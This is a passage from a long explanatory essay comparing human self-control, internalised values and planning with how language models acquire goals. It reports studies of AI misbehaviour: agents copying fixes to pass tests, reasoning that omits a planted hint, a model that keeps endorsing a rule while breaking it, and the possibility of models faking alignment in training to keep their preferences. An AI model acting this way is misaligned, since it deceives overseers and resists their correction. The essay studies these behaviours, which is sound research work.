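The result for alternating sums is surprising, because suppressing inner speech disrupts much the same task. One explanation is that people who rarely use inner speech have found substitutes, while people who have always relied on it have none ready when an experimenter suppresses it. Nedergaard told the University of Copenhagen (2024) that some participants tapped a different finger for each kind of problem.

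Talking aloud seems to be one substitute for inner speech. Among people who said they had talked aloud during the memory and rhyming tasks, those with little inner speech did about as well as the rest. But participants chose whether to talk, and Nedergaard and Lupyan warn that their study had limited power to detect this kind of effect. The study was also too small to find modest differences between the groups, so people with less inner speech could be slightly worse at switching between tasks.

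The results also do not show that some people have no inner speech at all, because the low group only reported less of it than most people and may still have some. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts that the results are an original contribution but calls the conclusion that some people have no inner speech unfounded. *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*, a reply to both papers, treats the absence of inner speech as a matter of experience rather than a theoretical construct. For the question of self-control, it may be enough to know that people who report very little inner speech can still keep track of a changing rule. Nedergaard and Lupyan did not test whether these people are any worse at saving money or getting up in the morning.

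### Deaf children and early language

Many deaf children have very little usable language in their early years. Around 95% have hearing parents who do not sign, according to *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills*, and some don't get regular access to a sign language until after age five to seven. If these children developed self-control as well as anyone else, that would be good evidence that self-control doesn't require language.

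The evidence mostly suggests that early access to language, including sign language, helps children develop self-control. Children who get language late have more cognitive, social and behavioural problems. *Sensory experience modulates the reorganization of auditory regions for executive processing* reports that deaf participants as a group were slower on every task in a set that tested abilities such as switching between tasks. In earlier studies, deaf people who had signed from birth were at least as fast as hearing people. Vissers and colleagues describe a survey in which deaf parents rated their deaf children, who had signed since birth, on planning, flexibility, self-restraint and similar abilities, and the average ratings were normal for the children's ages. Deaf children with deaf mothers also sign to themselves more often, and more maturely, than those with hearing mothers.

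So self-directed language doesn't require a voice, and early access to some language seems to matter. Deafness alone can't explain the difficulties if children who signed from birth don't have them. It is harder to say how much of this depends on inner speech, because a child without a shared language also misses explanations, friendships and much of what happens at school. Some apparent problems may not concern self-control. *Inattention, Impulsivity, and Hyperactivity in Deaf Children* states in its full title that these behaviours do not come from poor inhibitory control. One hypothesis is that deaf children pay more attention to the edges of their vision, which is useful to them but can look like distraction in a classroom.

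### A language model playing with blocks

Liang and colleagues asked whether a language model talks to itself the way children do. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no special training in step-by-step reasoning, to see what it would produce by default. They told it that it was a child alone in a room with blocks on the floor, aged three in half the trials and four in the other half. In each of eight trials, it produced twenty short replies in a row, with its earlier replies included in the input each time. After removing descriptions of actions, they had 509 utterances, including "Ooo, blocky!"

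Two researchers sorted these utterances, with close agreement, into ten categories that psychologists use for children's private speech, such as plans, exclamations, commands to oneself and descriptions of the task. Liang and colleagues then compared the share of utterances in each category with results from two studies of three- and four-year-olds.

| Comparison | Correlation across the ten categories |
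|---|---|
| GPT-4o and 32 children in a 2003 study | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o and 18 Turkish children in a 2021 study | 0.93 |
| The two groups of children | 0.13 |

Liang and colleagues think the difference comes from the tasks. The children in the 2003 study had a set goal, such as copying a model, and help reaching it. The Turkish children played freely, and in a sense GPT-4o did too. The two groups of children said very different things, so what children say evidently depends a great deal on what they are doing.

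The 0.93 correlation is also less impressive than it sounds, because with only ten categories, one that is large in both groups can produce much of a high value. Nearly half of GPT-4o's utterances (48.8%) described its surroundings or the task, and that category was also large among the Turkish children. GPT-4o was unlike a child in other ways. For example, it never went off topic, whereas a fifth of what the children in the 2003 study said fell outside the nine main categories.

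Even a perfect match with children's self-talk would be little evidence of what the talk does for the model. GPT-4o had no blocks, so its words could not help it build a tower. The instructions also invited it to play a child, and its training text presumably included many stories about children, an objection that Liang and colleagues raise themselves. It could therefore have imitated children's self-talk without using it for anything. To learn whether self-talk has a function in a model, researchers would have to take it away and see whether the model gets worse at something, as psychologists do with people in articulatory suppression.

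A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to a demanding task. Liang and colleagues asked an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-instruct, to recall lists of 100, 200 or 300 items in order. Its output included stray remarks like "as best you can", which did not appear with lists of seven. They compare this to children talking more when a task is hard. But they don't show that the remarks improved the model's recall, and the remarks may be filler, since a model that can't continue the list still has to produce some text.

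### What training adds to written reasoning

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, with a check that scores the final answer. Over many attempts, the model learns to write more of whatever helps, such as breaking a problem into parts or testing a guess and abandoning it if it fails.

Written reasoning helps a language model because the model produces text a piece at a time and takes its earlier text into account, so a result it has written down remains available for later steps. In this respect written reasoning is more like talking aloud than silent thought, and it may do for the model roughly what talking aloud did for Nedergaard and Lupyan's participants with little inner speech. It could also remind the model of its wider purpose. If a coding agent writes "the user needs this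 to work, so passing the tests isn't enough", that purpose can affect its next step. But more reasoning doesn't guarantee steadier behaviour, since Hägele and colleagues found that longer reasoning is associated with more erratic errors.

Reasoning can be useful without being honest, though. If the check scores only the answer, training favours reasoning that leads to good answers, whether or not it mentions everything that influenced them. Researchers can test whether the text affects the answer by cutting it short or inserting a mistake and seeing whether the answer changes. They can separately test whether the text leaves anything out by planting a hint, such as a note saying that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C because of the hint and its reasoning never mentions the professor, the reasoning has omitted a cause.

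Models sometimes use a hint without mentioning it, and people also misreport their own reasons. Signs of the problem appeared in models with no special training in reasoning. Liang and colleagues describe a study in which Mann and Gregory questioned an earlier model, text-davinci-003, about inner speech. The model said it had inner speech and passed some of the tests, such as detecting certain rhymes. With made-up words, its results were inconsistent and its explanations contradicted one another.

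This affects how much anyone can learn about an agent's goals by reading its reasoning. If a coding agent writes that it will copy a published fix because the tests will then pass, that is worth taking seriously. But an agent that writes a tidy derivation may still have copied the fix. If developers penalised any mention of copying, training would favour reasoning that doesn't mention it. The reasoning would look better but be less informative, because the agent could still be copying.

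### Agents that learn to talk to themselves

In *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) proposed building Vygotsky's sequence into autotelic agents, meaning agents that set their own goals. They cited robotics researchers who had connected Vygotsky with AI in the 1990s, but they thought the field had since lost track of the idea.

In their proposal, an agent shares a world with people who describe what it does, advise it and explain things. It learns to use this language and then to produce similar language for itself, so that it no longer needs them. The parallel with the girl and her jigsaw is deliberate. Their paper describes several early systems that had part of this ability. Some learned to describe their own behaviour as an onlooker would. Others turned an instruction into a list of smaller steps and then carried them out.

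IMAGINE, an earlier system built by some of the same researchers, bears most directly on goals. It made up new goals by recombining descriptions of old ones. For example, such an agent that had learned to feed a cat and water a plant might try feeding the plant. Earlier methods mostly produced goals that resembled what the agent had already experienced. Language let IMAGINE go further because it is easier to swap words in a sentence than to imagine an unfamiliar scene. An agent can arrive at goals that nobody gave it this way, although IMAGINE's were simple ones involving objects.

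Developers have since given AI systems much of this self-talk, but in a different order. Liang and colleagues describe Inner Monologue, a 2022 robot system in which a language model used reports of what was happening around the robot to decide what to do next. It succeeded more often than versions without this feedback, and when a plan turned out to be impossible, it could choose a different goal without anyone telling it to. Reasoning models take self-talk further, but their developers pretrain them on text before training them to reason and act. A child's self-talk begins as advice from someone guiding them through a task, while a model's comes from many people's writing and from whatever earned reward in training.

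Colas and colleagues listed long-term goals among the problems still to solve, as the agents of 2022 mostly pursued goals that lasted for one run at a task. They suggested that writing might help, since people use it to make their intentions last, from a note about the rubbish to the Ten Commandments. Today's agents can do a simple version of this if they can edit files, by leaving instructions for their next session. Without such a note or further training, the reasoning an agent wrote in one task has no effect on the next, whereas the girl with the jigsaw still knows about corners the next day.

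## How do other people's rules and values become a person's own, and how do they get into a model?

The girl with the jigsaw took over her father's method, but she already wanted to finish the puzzle. Adults often ask children to do things they don't want to do, such as spend an evening on fractions. If a boy does his homework at ten because his parents make him, and at seventeen without anyone asking, he has internalised a goal as well as a method.

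Developers of language models attempt something similar. They want a model to act on values they have chosen, even when nobody is checking, and some now train models on text about well-behaved AI systems or on documents that explain the reasons behind the rules. This training can change how a model behaves. But in one recent experiment, a few contrary examples reversed a model's behaviour, and the model still endorsed the value it had stopped following.

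### Why a boy does his homework

Sheldon and Kasser took the kinds of reason they asked adults about from self-determination theory, which the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci set out in the 1980s. According to the theory, people need to feel that they act by choice (autonomy), that they are capable (competence) and that others care about them (relatedness). *Meta-Theory*, a short statement of the theory's assumptions, says that people tend to fit new experiences into a coherent sense of self, but only with continuing support from those around them.

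Ryan and Deci, in *Self-Determination Theory and the Facilitation of Intrinsic Motivation, Social Development, and Well-Being*, published in 2000, put people's reasons for doing things they don't enjoy on a scale. A boy with maths homework could be at any of these points:

- external: he will lose his phone if he doesn't do it;
- introjected: nobody is checking, but he would feel guilty or stupid if he left it;
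- identified: he finds it dull, but he wants to be an engineer and thinks it matters;
- integrated: it matters to him, and he has also fitted it in with his other goals and values.

At one end of the scale, a boy has no intention of doing his homework, perhaps because he sees no point in it or thinks he can't do it. At the other end, he does his fractions because he finds them interesting, so he has nothing to internalise.

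The boy's reason for working affects what happens when his parents stop checking. If he works only to keep his phone, he will probably stop working. In *Building a Science of Motivated Persons*, Ryan, Deci and colleagues agree with older behaviourist research that rewards and punishments can motivate people powerfully in the short run, but that the behaviour fades once they end. People who work for a reward also concentrate on getting it and often do the work less well. The boy might copy a friend's answers, much as a coding agent copies a published fix to pass its tests.

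A person who works out of guilt keeps working without supervision but still feels pushed. Ryan and colleagues link this state to parents who show affection only when a child meets their standards, and to harsh self-criticism later.

If the boy has accepted that homework matters, he no longer feels pushed, but he may also hold a conflicting belief, such as that a good friend always comes out when asked. Ryan and colleagues say that people can keep such commitments separate, which can cause tension when both apply. Integration means making them consistent with one another and with deeper beliefs. For example, the boy might decide that good friends will wait until eight o'clock so he can do his homework first.

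Internalising rules therefore doesn't guarantee that someone's goals will fit together. A child who takes in both his parents' rule about homework and his friends' contempt for classmates who study hard now has values that conflict. Integration is the point on the scale of internalisation that comes closest to having goals that fit together. People can persist with much less internalisation, since guilt alone can keep someone at a task for years.

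Ryan and Deci don't think everyone moves through these points in order. A boy who admires his teacher, for example, might value homework from the first week. But they cite evidence that children's reasons generally become more internal over time, which fits Sheldon and Kasser's finding that older adults act less out of guilt and more because they endorse what they're doing.

Evidence for the scale is fairly good. In a 1989 study of schoolchildren that Ryan and Deci describe, reasons close together on the scale tended to occur together. Children with mostly external reasons showed less interest and effort and tended to blame others, such as the teacher, for bad results. Introjected reasons were associated with more effort, but also with more anxiety and worse coping after failure. Identified reasons were associated with effort and enjoyment of school. These are correlations, so they don't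 show that the reasons caused the outcomes. A child may, for example, come to value maths because he does well at it.

### Giving reasons without applying pressure

Experiments can show whether the way adults present a rule affects how people take it in. In a laboratory study reported in *Facilitating Internalization*, Deci, Eghrari and colleagues (1994) gave people an uninteresting task and varied whether they offered a meaningful reason for it, acknowledged how the person might feel about it, and conveyed choice instead of pressure. A parent who did all three might tell a boy that he will need fractions for next term's science, admit that the worksheet is dull, and let him choose whether to do it before or after dinner.

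According to Ryan and Deci's summary, people who got a reason along with this kind of support internalised the task more and tended to integrate it. People in controlling conditions internalised it less, and tended to get no further than guilt and pressure. Because the experimenters set the conditions, the difference is good evidence of cause and effect. It is weaker evidence about lasting goals, because nobody had to keep up a laboratory task for years.

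Field research covers longer periods but gives weaker evidence of causes. One study that Ryan and Deci cite followed medical students over time in a course that taught them to value attention to patients' psychological and social circumstances as well as their illnesses. Students whose instructors gave them more say and more explanation took in more of these values.

*Pathways to Student Motivation* (Bureau, Howard and colleagues, 2021) combined 144 studies of more than 79,000 students. Students whose teachers and parents supported their autonomy tended to have more self-determined reasons for studying, and teachers' support predicted this better than parents' did. Mammadov and Schroeder (2023), who pooled 153 studies with 213,612 participants, also treat autonomy support as important in education.

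Even with large samples, these studies leave it unclear what causes what, because they mostly rely on students' impressions of their teachers. A student who already likes a subject may see its teacher as more supportive.

A similar analysis, *Leader autonomy support in the workplace* (Slemp, Kern and colleagues, 2018), pooled 72 studies with 32,870 participants. Employees who saw their managers as supportive had much more autonomous motivation, but no less controlled motivation, which comes from rewards, threats and guilt. If the two were opposite ends of a single scale, employees with supportive managers should have had less controlled motivation. Perhaps a good manager gives people a reason to care about the work, but they still worry about their pay and reputation. Ryan and colleagues accept that several motives usually coexist in one person, and researchers disagree about whether a single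 score can represent the mixture.

### What critics dispute

The longest dispute is about rewards. Ryan and Deci claim that people become less interested in a task when they expect a tangible reward for doing it. *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) reports that psychologists had by then argued about this for more than forty years and published nine meta-analyses on it. It concludes that interest and incentives both help to predict how well people do. So paying the boy for his homework may reduce his interest in maths, but it needn't ruin his work.

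Researchers also disagree about what supporting autonomy involves. *Blending Teacher Autonomy Support and Provision of Structure in the Classroom* (Patzak and Zhang, 2025) points out that some studies treat structure, such as clear rules and expectations, as separate from autonomy support but helpful to it. Others treat the two as the same, and still others treat them as opposites. A teacher who sets a firm deadline and explains it could therefore count as supportive in one study and controlling in another.

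Ryan and Deci define autonomy as a feeling of willingness, which people can have when they defer to others. A boy who is glad to study for the honour of his family counts as autonomous under this definition. Some theorists instead equate autonomy with individualism, which would make Ryan and Deci's theory a poor fit for societies that put family or community first. In response, Ryan and Deci cite a study of Koreans and Americans in which autonomy was more strongly associated with collectivist attitudes than with individualist ones.

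It is also unclear how far endorsing a rule leads people to follow it. In *Autonomy over authority*, Tovmasyan, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) asked 133 healthcare workers about an invented law that would oblige clinicians to share sensitive patient data to make medical AI fairer. People who agreed with reasons such as the law's fairness were much more willing to follow it (a correlation of .63). Fear of punishment and concern for reputation made no measurable difference, though results were mixed across the paper's three studies. Because the law was invented, participants could only state an intention. Tovmasyan and colleagues discuss the "value-action gap", best known from people who endorse protecting the environment but don't act to protect it.

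### Timetables and stories

People learn more than rules from their culture. The boy with the homework rule knows what to do tonight, but he learns what the work is for and what comes next from a sequence of events that everyone around him seems to know, perhaps exams, university, a job, marriage and children. In 2004 the psychologists Dorthe Berntsen and David Rubin called such sequences life scripts, meaning a culture's shared expectations about which events make up a life and when they should happen.

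Scripts can help goals last, because they save people from working out each step. The student who wants to be a doctor doesn't have to work out when to apply to medical school, and if she falls behind, her relatives will notice. Some of what looks like her persistence comes from other people's expectations. The script still leaves her choice of career open. In one version of her story, she switched from medicine to law but kept to the same timetable.

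In *Personal, Master, and Alternative Narratives*, McLean and Syed (2015) use the term master narratives for the stories a culture shares about how people live. Some concern the course of a life, some concern the shape a story should have, and others concern particular events. McLean and Syed describe them as ubiquitous, useful, invisible, rigid and compulsory. The story of the hard-working child who becomes a doctor is a plausible example. It is widespread, and it helps a medical student explain her long hours. She might hardly notice it until she told her family she was leaving to become a street musician, and then she would have to justify her choice in a way she never had to justify medicine.

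McLean and Syed propose studying how people negotiate between master narratives and their own stories, and how master narratives limit the identities people can construct. They offer a framework for research, so they don't measure how much a master narrative changes what anyone does.

### When a metric becomes a value

Culture can also make a person's goals clearer and more coherent by narrowing them. In the philosophy paper *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes two of a relative's friends, who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. On a long holiday in Europe, they turned down the opera and cancelled dinners because they had not walked enough. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was clear and always available, and nothing comparable measured the other things they cared about.

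C. Thi Nguyen calls it value capture when someone whose values are rich or still forming meets a simplified version of them in an institution or device, and lets that version dominate their decisions without adapting it. This can be voluntary. Many people, for example, buy a step counter because they want the motivation.

His main example is US News and World Report's ranking of American law schools. He cites the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who report that before the rankings, some schools specialised in research and others in serving their local communities, and applicants often visited schools and thought about what they wanted from a legal career. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants aimed for the highest-ranked school that would take them. Some had practical reasons, since employers look at rankings too, but Espeland and Sauder concluded that most seemed to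 care about rank for its own sake.

Incentives can't explain every case. When the United Nations published its Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, it warned that the score was a gross oversimplification. Nguyen reports that governments still became very invested in raising their rank, although nobody had attached a reward to it.

Capture makes people more coherent in every sense defined earlier. Someone who cares only about rank can compare any two schools without contradiction, arrange everything else around getting in, and keep the same aim for years. Nguyen grants these benefits but objects that an institution chooses its metrics partly because they are easy to measure and compare at scale, so a person who adopts one gives up adjusting their values to their own circumstances.

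Self-determination theory's scale might not detect this. An applicant who fully believes in the rankings would rate her reasons as freely chosen, so her value would look well internalised, but Nguyen would still say she had taken it ready-made. The scale mainly measures whether people endorse a value, while Nguyen cares about whether they have adapted it, which is closer to what the theory calls integration.

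People can use a metric without being captured by it. Someone who counts steps for three months, asks whether they feel healthier, and stops if they don't is still judging the metric by their wider idea of health. Capture can also be partial. An academic may sincerely say that she values truth but judge each of her papers by how often others cite it. Nguyen calls this application capture, because the metric has replaced her working test of success without changing how she describes her values. Similarly, the boy with the maths homework could say that he wants to understand fractions but judge every evening by his mark.

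### A model gets every script at once

A child encounters rules and stories gradually, mostly through people who know him. In pretraining, a language model encounters an enormous range of them together, including those of the dutiful pupil, the exam cheat and the street musician, and at this stage none of them is specifically its own.

The text also contains scripts for AI systems, and in many of them the machine turns on its makers. A model later trained to act as an AI assistant might learn from these stories how an AI assistant behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pretraining four versions of a small language model that differed only in how their text portrayed AI. One had ordinary web text, and another had the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two had ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in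 which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved well in one version's documents and badly in the other's.

They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios, each with two options. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it pursue the model's own. Some questions came from articles, and the extra documents covered similar situations. Others came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

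| Text about AI in pretraining | Bad option chosen, article questions | Bad option chosen, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, even on the textbook questions. The evidence that stories about bad AI make a model behave badly is weaker. The model with extra bad examples scored about 50% on the article questions, the same as choosing at random, and did no worse than the ordinary model on the textbook questions. Removing text about AI helped, which suggests that ordinary web text has some harmful influence.

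The models still differed after further training to follow instructions and behave safely. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on examples of well-behaved AI chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AI now did better than the ordinary one too. Tice and colleagues suggest that familiarity with bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away. A similar case in people would be a child who understands a temptation because he has heard stories about it.

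The models were small and well behind the leading ones, and Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run of each kind. In the test, each model also made just a single choice between two written options, so the results show what a model predicts an AI assistant would pick, not what the model would do in a long task.

OpenAI tried the approach on a model that went through reasoning training, and reported mostly negative results in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* Training on documents about badly behaved AI made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. It also didn't carry over to more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, where models trained on good and bad documents scored about the same. So text about AI can change how a model expects AI to behave, but the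 evidence that this change lasts through the training a modern agent receives is weak.

### Explaining the rules to a model

Developers also write documents describing the values and character they want a model to have, such as Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models. Training on stated reasons reflects a hope similar to the idea behind the 1994 experiment, that someone who knows the reason for a rule will apply it better than someone who has only practised it.

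Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on synthetic documents discussing a model specification, after pretraining but before the usual training in good behaviour. A post about the work, also titled *Model Spec Midtraining*, describes two models. One was trained on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to valuing affordability, and the other on documents that attributed the same preferences to pro-American values. Both were then trained on the same conversations expressing those preferences. Each model went on to favour the value in its documents, even on subjects other than cheese.

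The same behaviour can have more than one explanation, and here the documents determined which one the model applied to new cases. Li and colleagues also report that the method substantially reduced harmful behaviour by models acting as agents.

This is like giving a child a reason, except that the model can't argue or decline. In self-determination theory, a reason leads to integration because the person can weigh it, under little pressure, against other things they value. Li and colleagues' results show only that a stated reason can guide how a model generalises.

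### A model that endorses a rule and breaks it

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how well such values hold up. They invented a world in which a model assigns trading ships to routes, aiming either to follow a charter of seven rules or to maximise profit. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an openly available model, on a large body of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and then on 8,192 examples of assignments in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When they then tested it on cases where the two conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time.

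They then repeated the process, except that in 164 of the examples (2%), the charter and profit conflicted and the example showed the profitable choice. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, however, it still knew the rules and endorsed the charter about as often as the model that followed it.

This looks a lot like application capture. The model describes its values the same way as before but chooses by a different criterion. It also became more sensitive to price. The ship that met the charter's requirements usually cost about one and a half times as much as the cheapest. As that premium rose, the model without contrary examples kept choosing the ship that met the requirements, while the model with contrary examples increasingly abandoned the charter.

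The preference for profit was fragile too. A model trained on documents about profit-maximising dispatchers chose profit 92% of the time, but only 46% after training on the same proportion of contrary examples. Good values are therefore not especially hard to instil. One fairly innocent explanation is that the 164 examples were the only ones that showed what to do when the motives conflicted, and all of them pointed the same way. A new employee who saw her manager choose the cheap ship every time it mattered would also conclude that the charter was for show, though she might still praise it in meetings.

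Two further experiments are harder to explain in that way. In one, the examples all favoured the charter but showed only five of its seven rules. The model had read about the other two and followed them 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read about the charter. For a smaller model, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone following them. A person who had adopted the charter as their own would presumably follow all seven.

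In the other experiment, Baines and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning instead of examples, on tasks where the choice that followed the charter was also the profitable one. When the model answered directly, its preference for the charter mostly disappeared. When it could reason in writing first, it sometimes quoted the charter's phrases, used them to narrow its options, and then picked the profitable ship.

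Baines and colleagues caution that AI companies may use better methods than the public ones their study copied. They also cite earlier work in which some effects of such documents survived later training, including reinforcement learning.

### Telling compliance from commitment

The difference between obeying a rule and caring about it is partly one of feeling in people, and psychologists mostly study it by asking them. Asking is a poor test for a model, since the model in the ship experiment gave nearly the same answers whether or not it followed the charter. *Can Social Concepts Support Value Conflict Resolution in Language Models?* (Biro, 2026) cites research by Shen and others in which language models often endorsed a value and then chose an action that contradicted it. People do this too, so the gap doesn't prove that models have no values, but it does mean that researchers have to look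 at behaviour.

On the theory's scale, someone who acts for a reward should stop when the reward and the supervision end, so researchers can check whether a model behaves differently when it has no sign that anyone will score or see the result. They can increase what the model must give up to keep to a value, as Baines and colleagues did, to see how much that value weighs against other considerations. Baines and colleagues also used unseen rules to test whether a model had learned a principle or only a set of practised responses.

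A firm habit could pass some of these tests, though. A boy might do every worksheet for years, at some sacrifice and with nobody watching, without knowing why. A boy who values learning will skip a worksheet on something he has already mastered, because it no longer helps him learn, and read ahead instead. A similar test for a model would include cases where following the letter of a rule defeats its stated purpose, and cases where the purpose calls for something that no rule mentions. A model that held the value should break the rule in the first kind of case and go beyond it in the second. This is awkward for developers, who often want a model to keep to a rule even when it has reasoned its way to an exception.

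Resistance to change is another sign that a person is committed to their values, and people admire those who can't be talked out of their principles. In a model, the same resistance could be dangerous. Tice and colleagues discuss the possibility that a model might recognise that it is in training and pretend to go along in order to keep its existing preferences. If those preferences were wrong, the resistance that shows the model is committed to them would also stop developers from correcting them.

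Baines and colleagues made up the ships and the charter so that nothing the model had learned in pretraining would interfere, which left the charter with few connections to anything else the model had learned. A person's integrated values depend on one another, and this helps keep them in place. The student who gave up honesty would also have to rethink her friendships and what kind of doctor she could be. Honesty is also connected to trust, promises and reputation throughout the text that models train on. If researchers ran the same test with honesty in place of the charter, and 2% of contrary examples reversed it just as easily, that would suggest that those connections do little to protect a model's values.

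## How do plans hold competing desires in line, and do AI agents need them to?

The student who wants to be a doctor has made her parents' belief in hard work her own. On Sunday she plans to spend Thursday evening revising, but on Thursday she goes to the bar instead. She values medicine as much as she did on Sunday, but when she makes the choice, the evening at the bar is only an hour off and the exam isn't until June. Psychologists trace this kind of reversal to the way people value delayed rewards, and there is fairly good evidence that planning ahead helps people resist it.

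An AI agent plans too, but mainly to get the steps of a task in the right order. Nobody has shown that it has appetites that fade and return like the student's. When researchers test how patient language models are, recent leading models give patient and fairly consistent answers, but those answers are weak evidence of what an agent would pursue over weeks or months.

### Why Sunday's choice doesn't last until Thursday

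People value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, give the equation that approximately describes this:

V = A/(1 + kD)

Here V is what the reward is worth to someone now, A is its amount and D is the delay. The number k measures how steeply the person discounts, meaning how fast a reward loses value as the delay grows.

Suppose the student's k is 1 per day, which is far higher than people usually show for money but keeps the arithmetic simple. She can have a reward worth 50 now or one worth 100 after a day and a half. The immediate reward keeps its full value of 50, but the delayed one is worth only 100/(1 + 1.5), or 40, to her now, so she takes the 50.

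Now suppose the smaller reward is ten days away and the larger one eleven and a half. The smaller is worth 50/11, about 4.5, and the larger 100/12.5, or 8, so she prefers the larger. Both values rise as the days pass, but the smaller reward's value rises faster near the end, and the two are equal half a day before the smaller one arrives. Until then she plans to wait for the 100, but in the last twelve hours she prefers the 50.

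Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting, after the shape of the curve, and the reversal depends on that shape. Under exponential discounting, a reward loses the same fraction of its value with each day of waiting, so an extra day and a half always reduces the larger reward by the same proportion. An exponential discounter can be extremely impatient, but she would be equally impatient on Sunday and Thursday and would never plan to revise in the first place.

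Stein and Madden review research linking steep discounting to smoking, drinking, obesity and failing to take prescribed medicine. They also cite experiments in which making people discount less reduced how much they consumed or valued cigarettes and alcohol. This suggests that discounting partly causes the behaviour, and that the curve describes more than choices about money.

### Bargaining with later selves

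The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that a person with a hyperbolic discount curve is like a series of people with partly conflicting interests. Sunday's student wants Thursday's student to revise but cannot force her to. A review of Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a drinker whose morning plans fail by the afternoon. He needs a way to get through the hours when he would rather drink than work.

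Ainslie's solution is a kind of bargain. On Thursday, the student knows that she will face the same choice next week, and that what she does tonight is good evidence of what she will do then. If she goes out tonight, she can expect to go out every Thursday and fail the exam, whereas if she stays in, she can expect to keep staying in, so she is choosing between two series of evenings.

Suppose she has to choose between 50 at once and 100 after a day and a half, and she faces this choice four times, five days apart. She treats the four choices as one policy. Her k is still 1 per day, and the table shows what each reward is worth to her today.

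| When the choice comes up | Taking the 50 | Waiting for the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| In 5 days | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| In 10 days | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| In 15 days | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Total before rounding | 66.0 | 67.0 |

The total for waiting is now slightly higher. Her patience hasn't changed, but each later choice favours the 100, and together these gains outweigh the 10 she gives up today. If she counted only three choices, taking the 50 would still win, by 62.9 to 61.3. Adding more identical choices would not change which option an exponential discounter prefers, because every pair of rewards would favour the same one.

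The bargain is fragile because it works only while tonight counts as a precedent. If tonight is a friend's birthday, the student can go to the bar and still expect to stay in on ordinary Thursdays. The later evenings then no longer depend on tonight's choice, and the 50 is again the larger value. On Ainslie's account, this is why clear rules work better than vague ones. "No bar on nights before lectures" leaves little to argue about, whereas "not too often" can excuse any particular night. If the student lapses without a good excuse, she loses more than an evening, because she will trust her rule less next time.

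In *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, Ainslie argues that an intention must be stable to prevail for long, and that stability requires the standard properties of rational choice, such as preferences that don't form cycles or change with context. If he is right, consistent choice helps to produce persistence, and people achieve that consistency through self-control instead of starting with it. A wish can last for years without much consistency, but Ainslie's claim is about whether it prevails over competing desires when the person has to choose.

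The philosopher Michael Bratman has objected that someone who makes this bargain seems to confuse a sign with a cause. If the student is going to give in next week anyway, staying in tonight won't prevent it, even if it looks like a good sign. Ainslie can reply that her record does affect her later choices, because next week she will look back at tonight when she decides whether her rule is worth keeping. This answers the objection only if people do consult their record this way, which experiments can test.

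### Do people bundle their choices?

*A brief review of choice bundling* (2020) gives the example of a smoker who replaces "should I smoke today?" with "should I smoke this month?". Kirby and Guastello tested choice bundling in 2001, and the systematic review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* describes their design. Participants faced a series of choices over time between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. One group made each choice separately. A second group could do the same, but at the first choice the experimenters suggested that it would usually predict the later ones. A third group had to make one choice for the whole series.

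People in the third group discounted the future least, as expected from the table. People in the second group also discounted less than those who simply chose each time, though the effect was smaller. The second group's result matters more for Ainslie's theory because nothing bound these participants to their first choice. Merely thinking of it as a precedent made them more patient. A later experiment with the same design found the same pattern. Of the four bundling experiments counted in the review, three had positive results.

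Stein and Madden point out a flaw in these experiments. A bundle of several rewards is worth more than a single reward, and people discount large sums less steeply than small ones, so participants might have waited because more money was at stake. Stein and Madden therefore kept the total the same. They asked 252 American adults online to choose between $500 now and $1,000 later, first as single payments and then split into three or nine instalments, though some participants saw the conditions in the opposite order. One split choice was between three payments of about $167, starting today, and three of about $333, starting in three weeks.

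People accepted longer waits when the money came in instalments, and the effect was largest with nine payments. On average, the results were close to what the formula predicts when the values of all the payments are added up. The money was imaginary, though, and participants couldn't change their minds halfway through. The study therefore supports the arithmetic behind Ainslie's theory better than it supports his claim that people bargain with themselves.

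Seeing a choice as one of a series can also weaken self-control. Someone who expects to eat well for the rest of the week may feel free to have cake today, and some researchers have proposed that people generally behave this way when they see a choice as one of many. The effect on self-control may depend on whether the person treats today's choice as a sign of what they will choose later or as an exception that later choices will make up for.

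### Settling the question in advance

On Ainslie's account, the student still weighs the bar against the exam on Thursday, but has more reasons to favor the exam. Bratman's book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) describes how she could avoid weighing them. Her desire to revise is one consideration among many, but once she intends to revise, she treats the question as settled unless something important changes.

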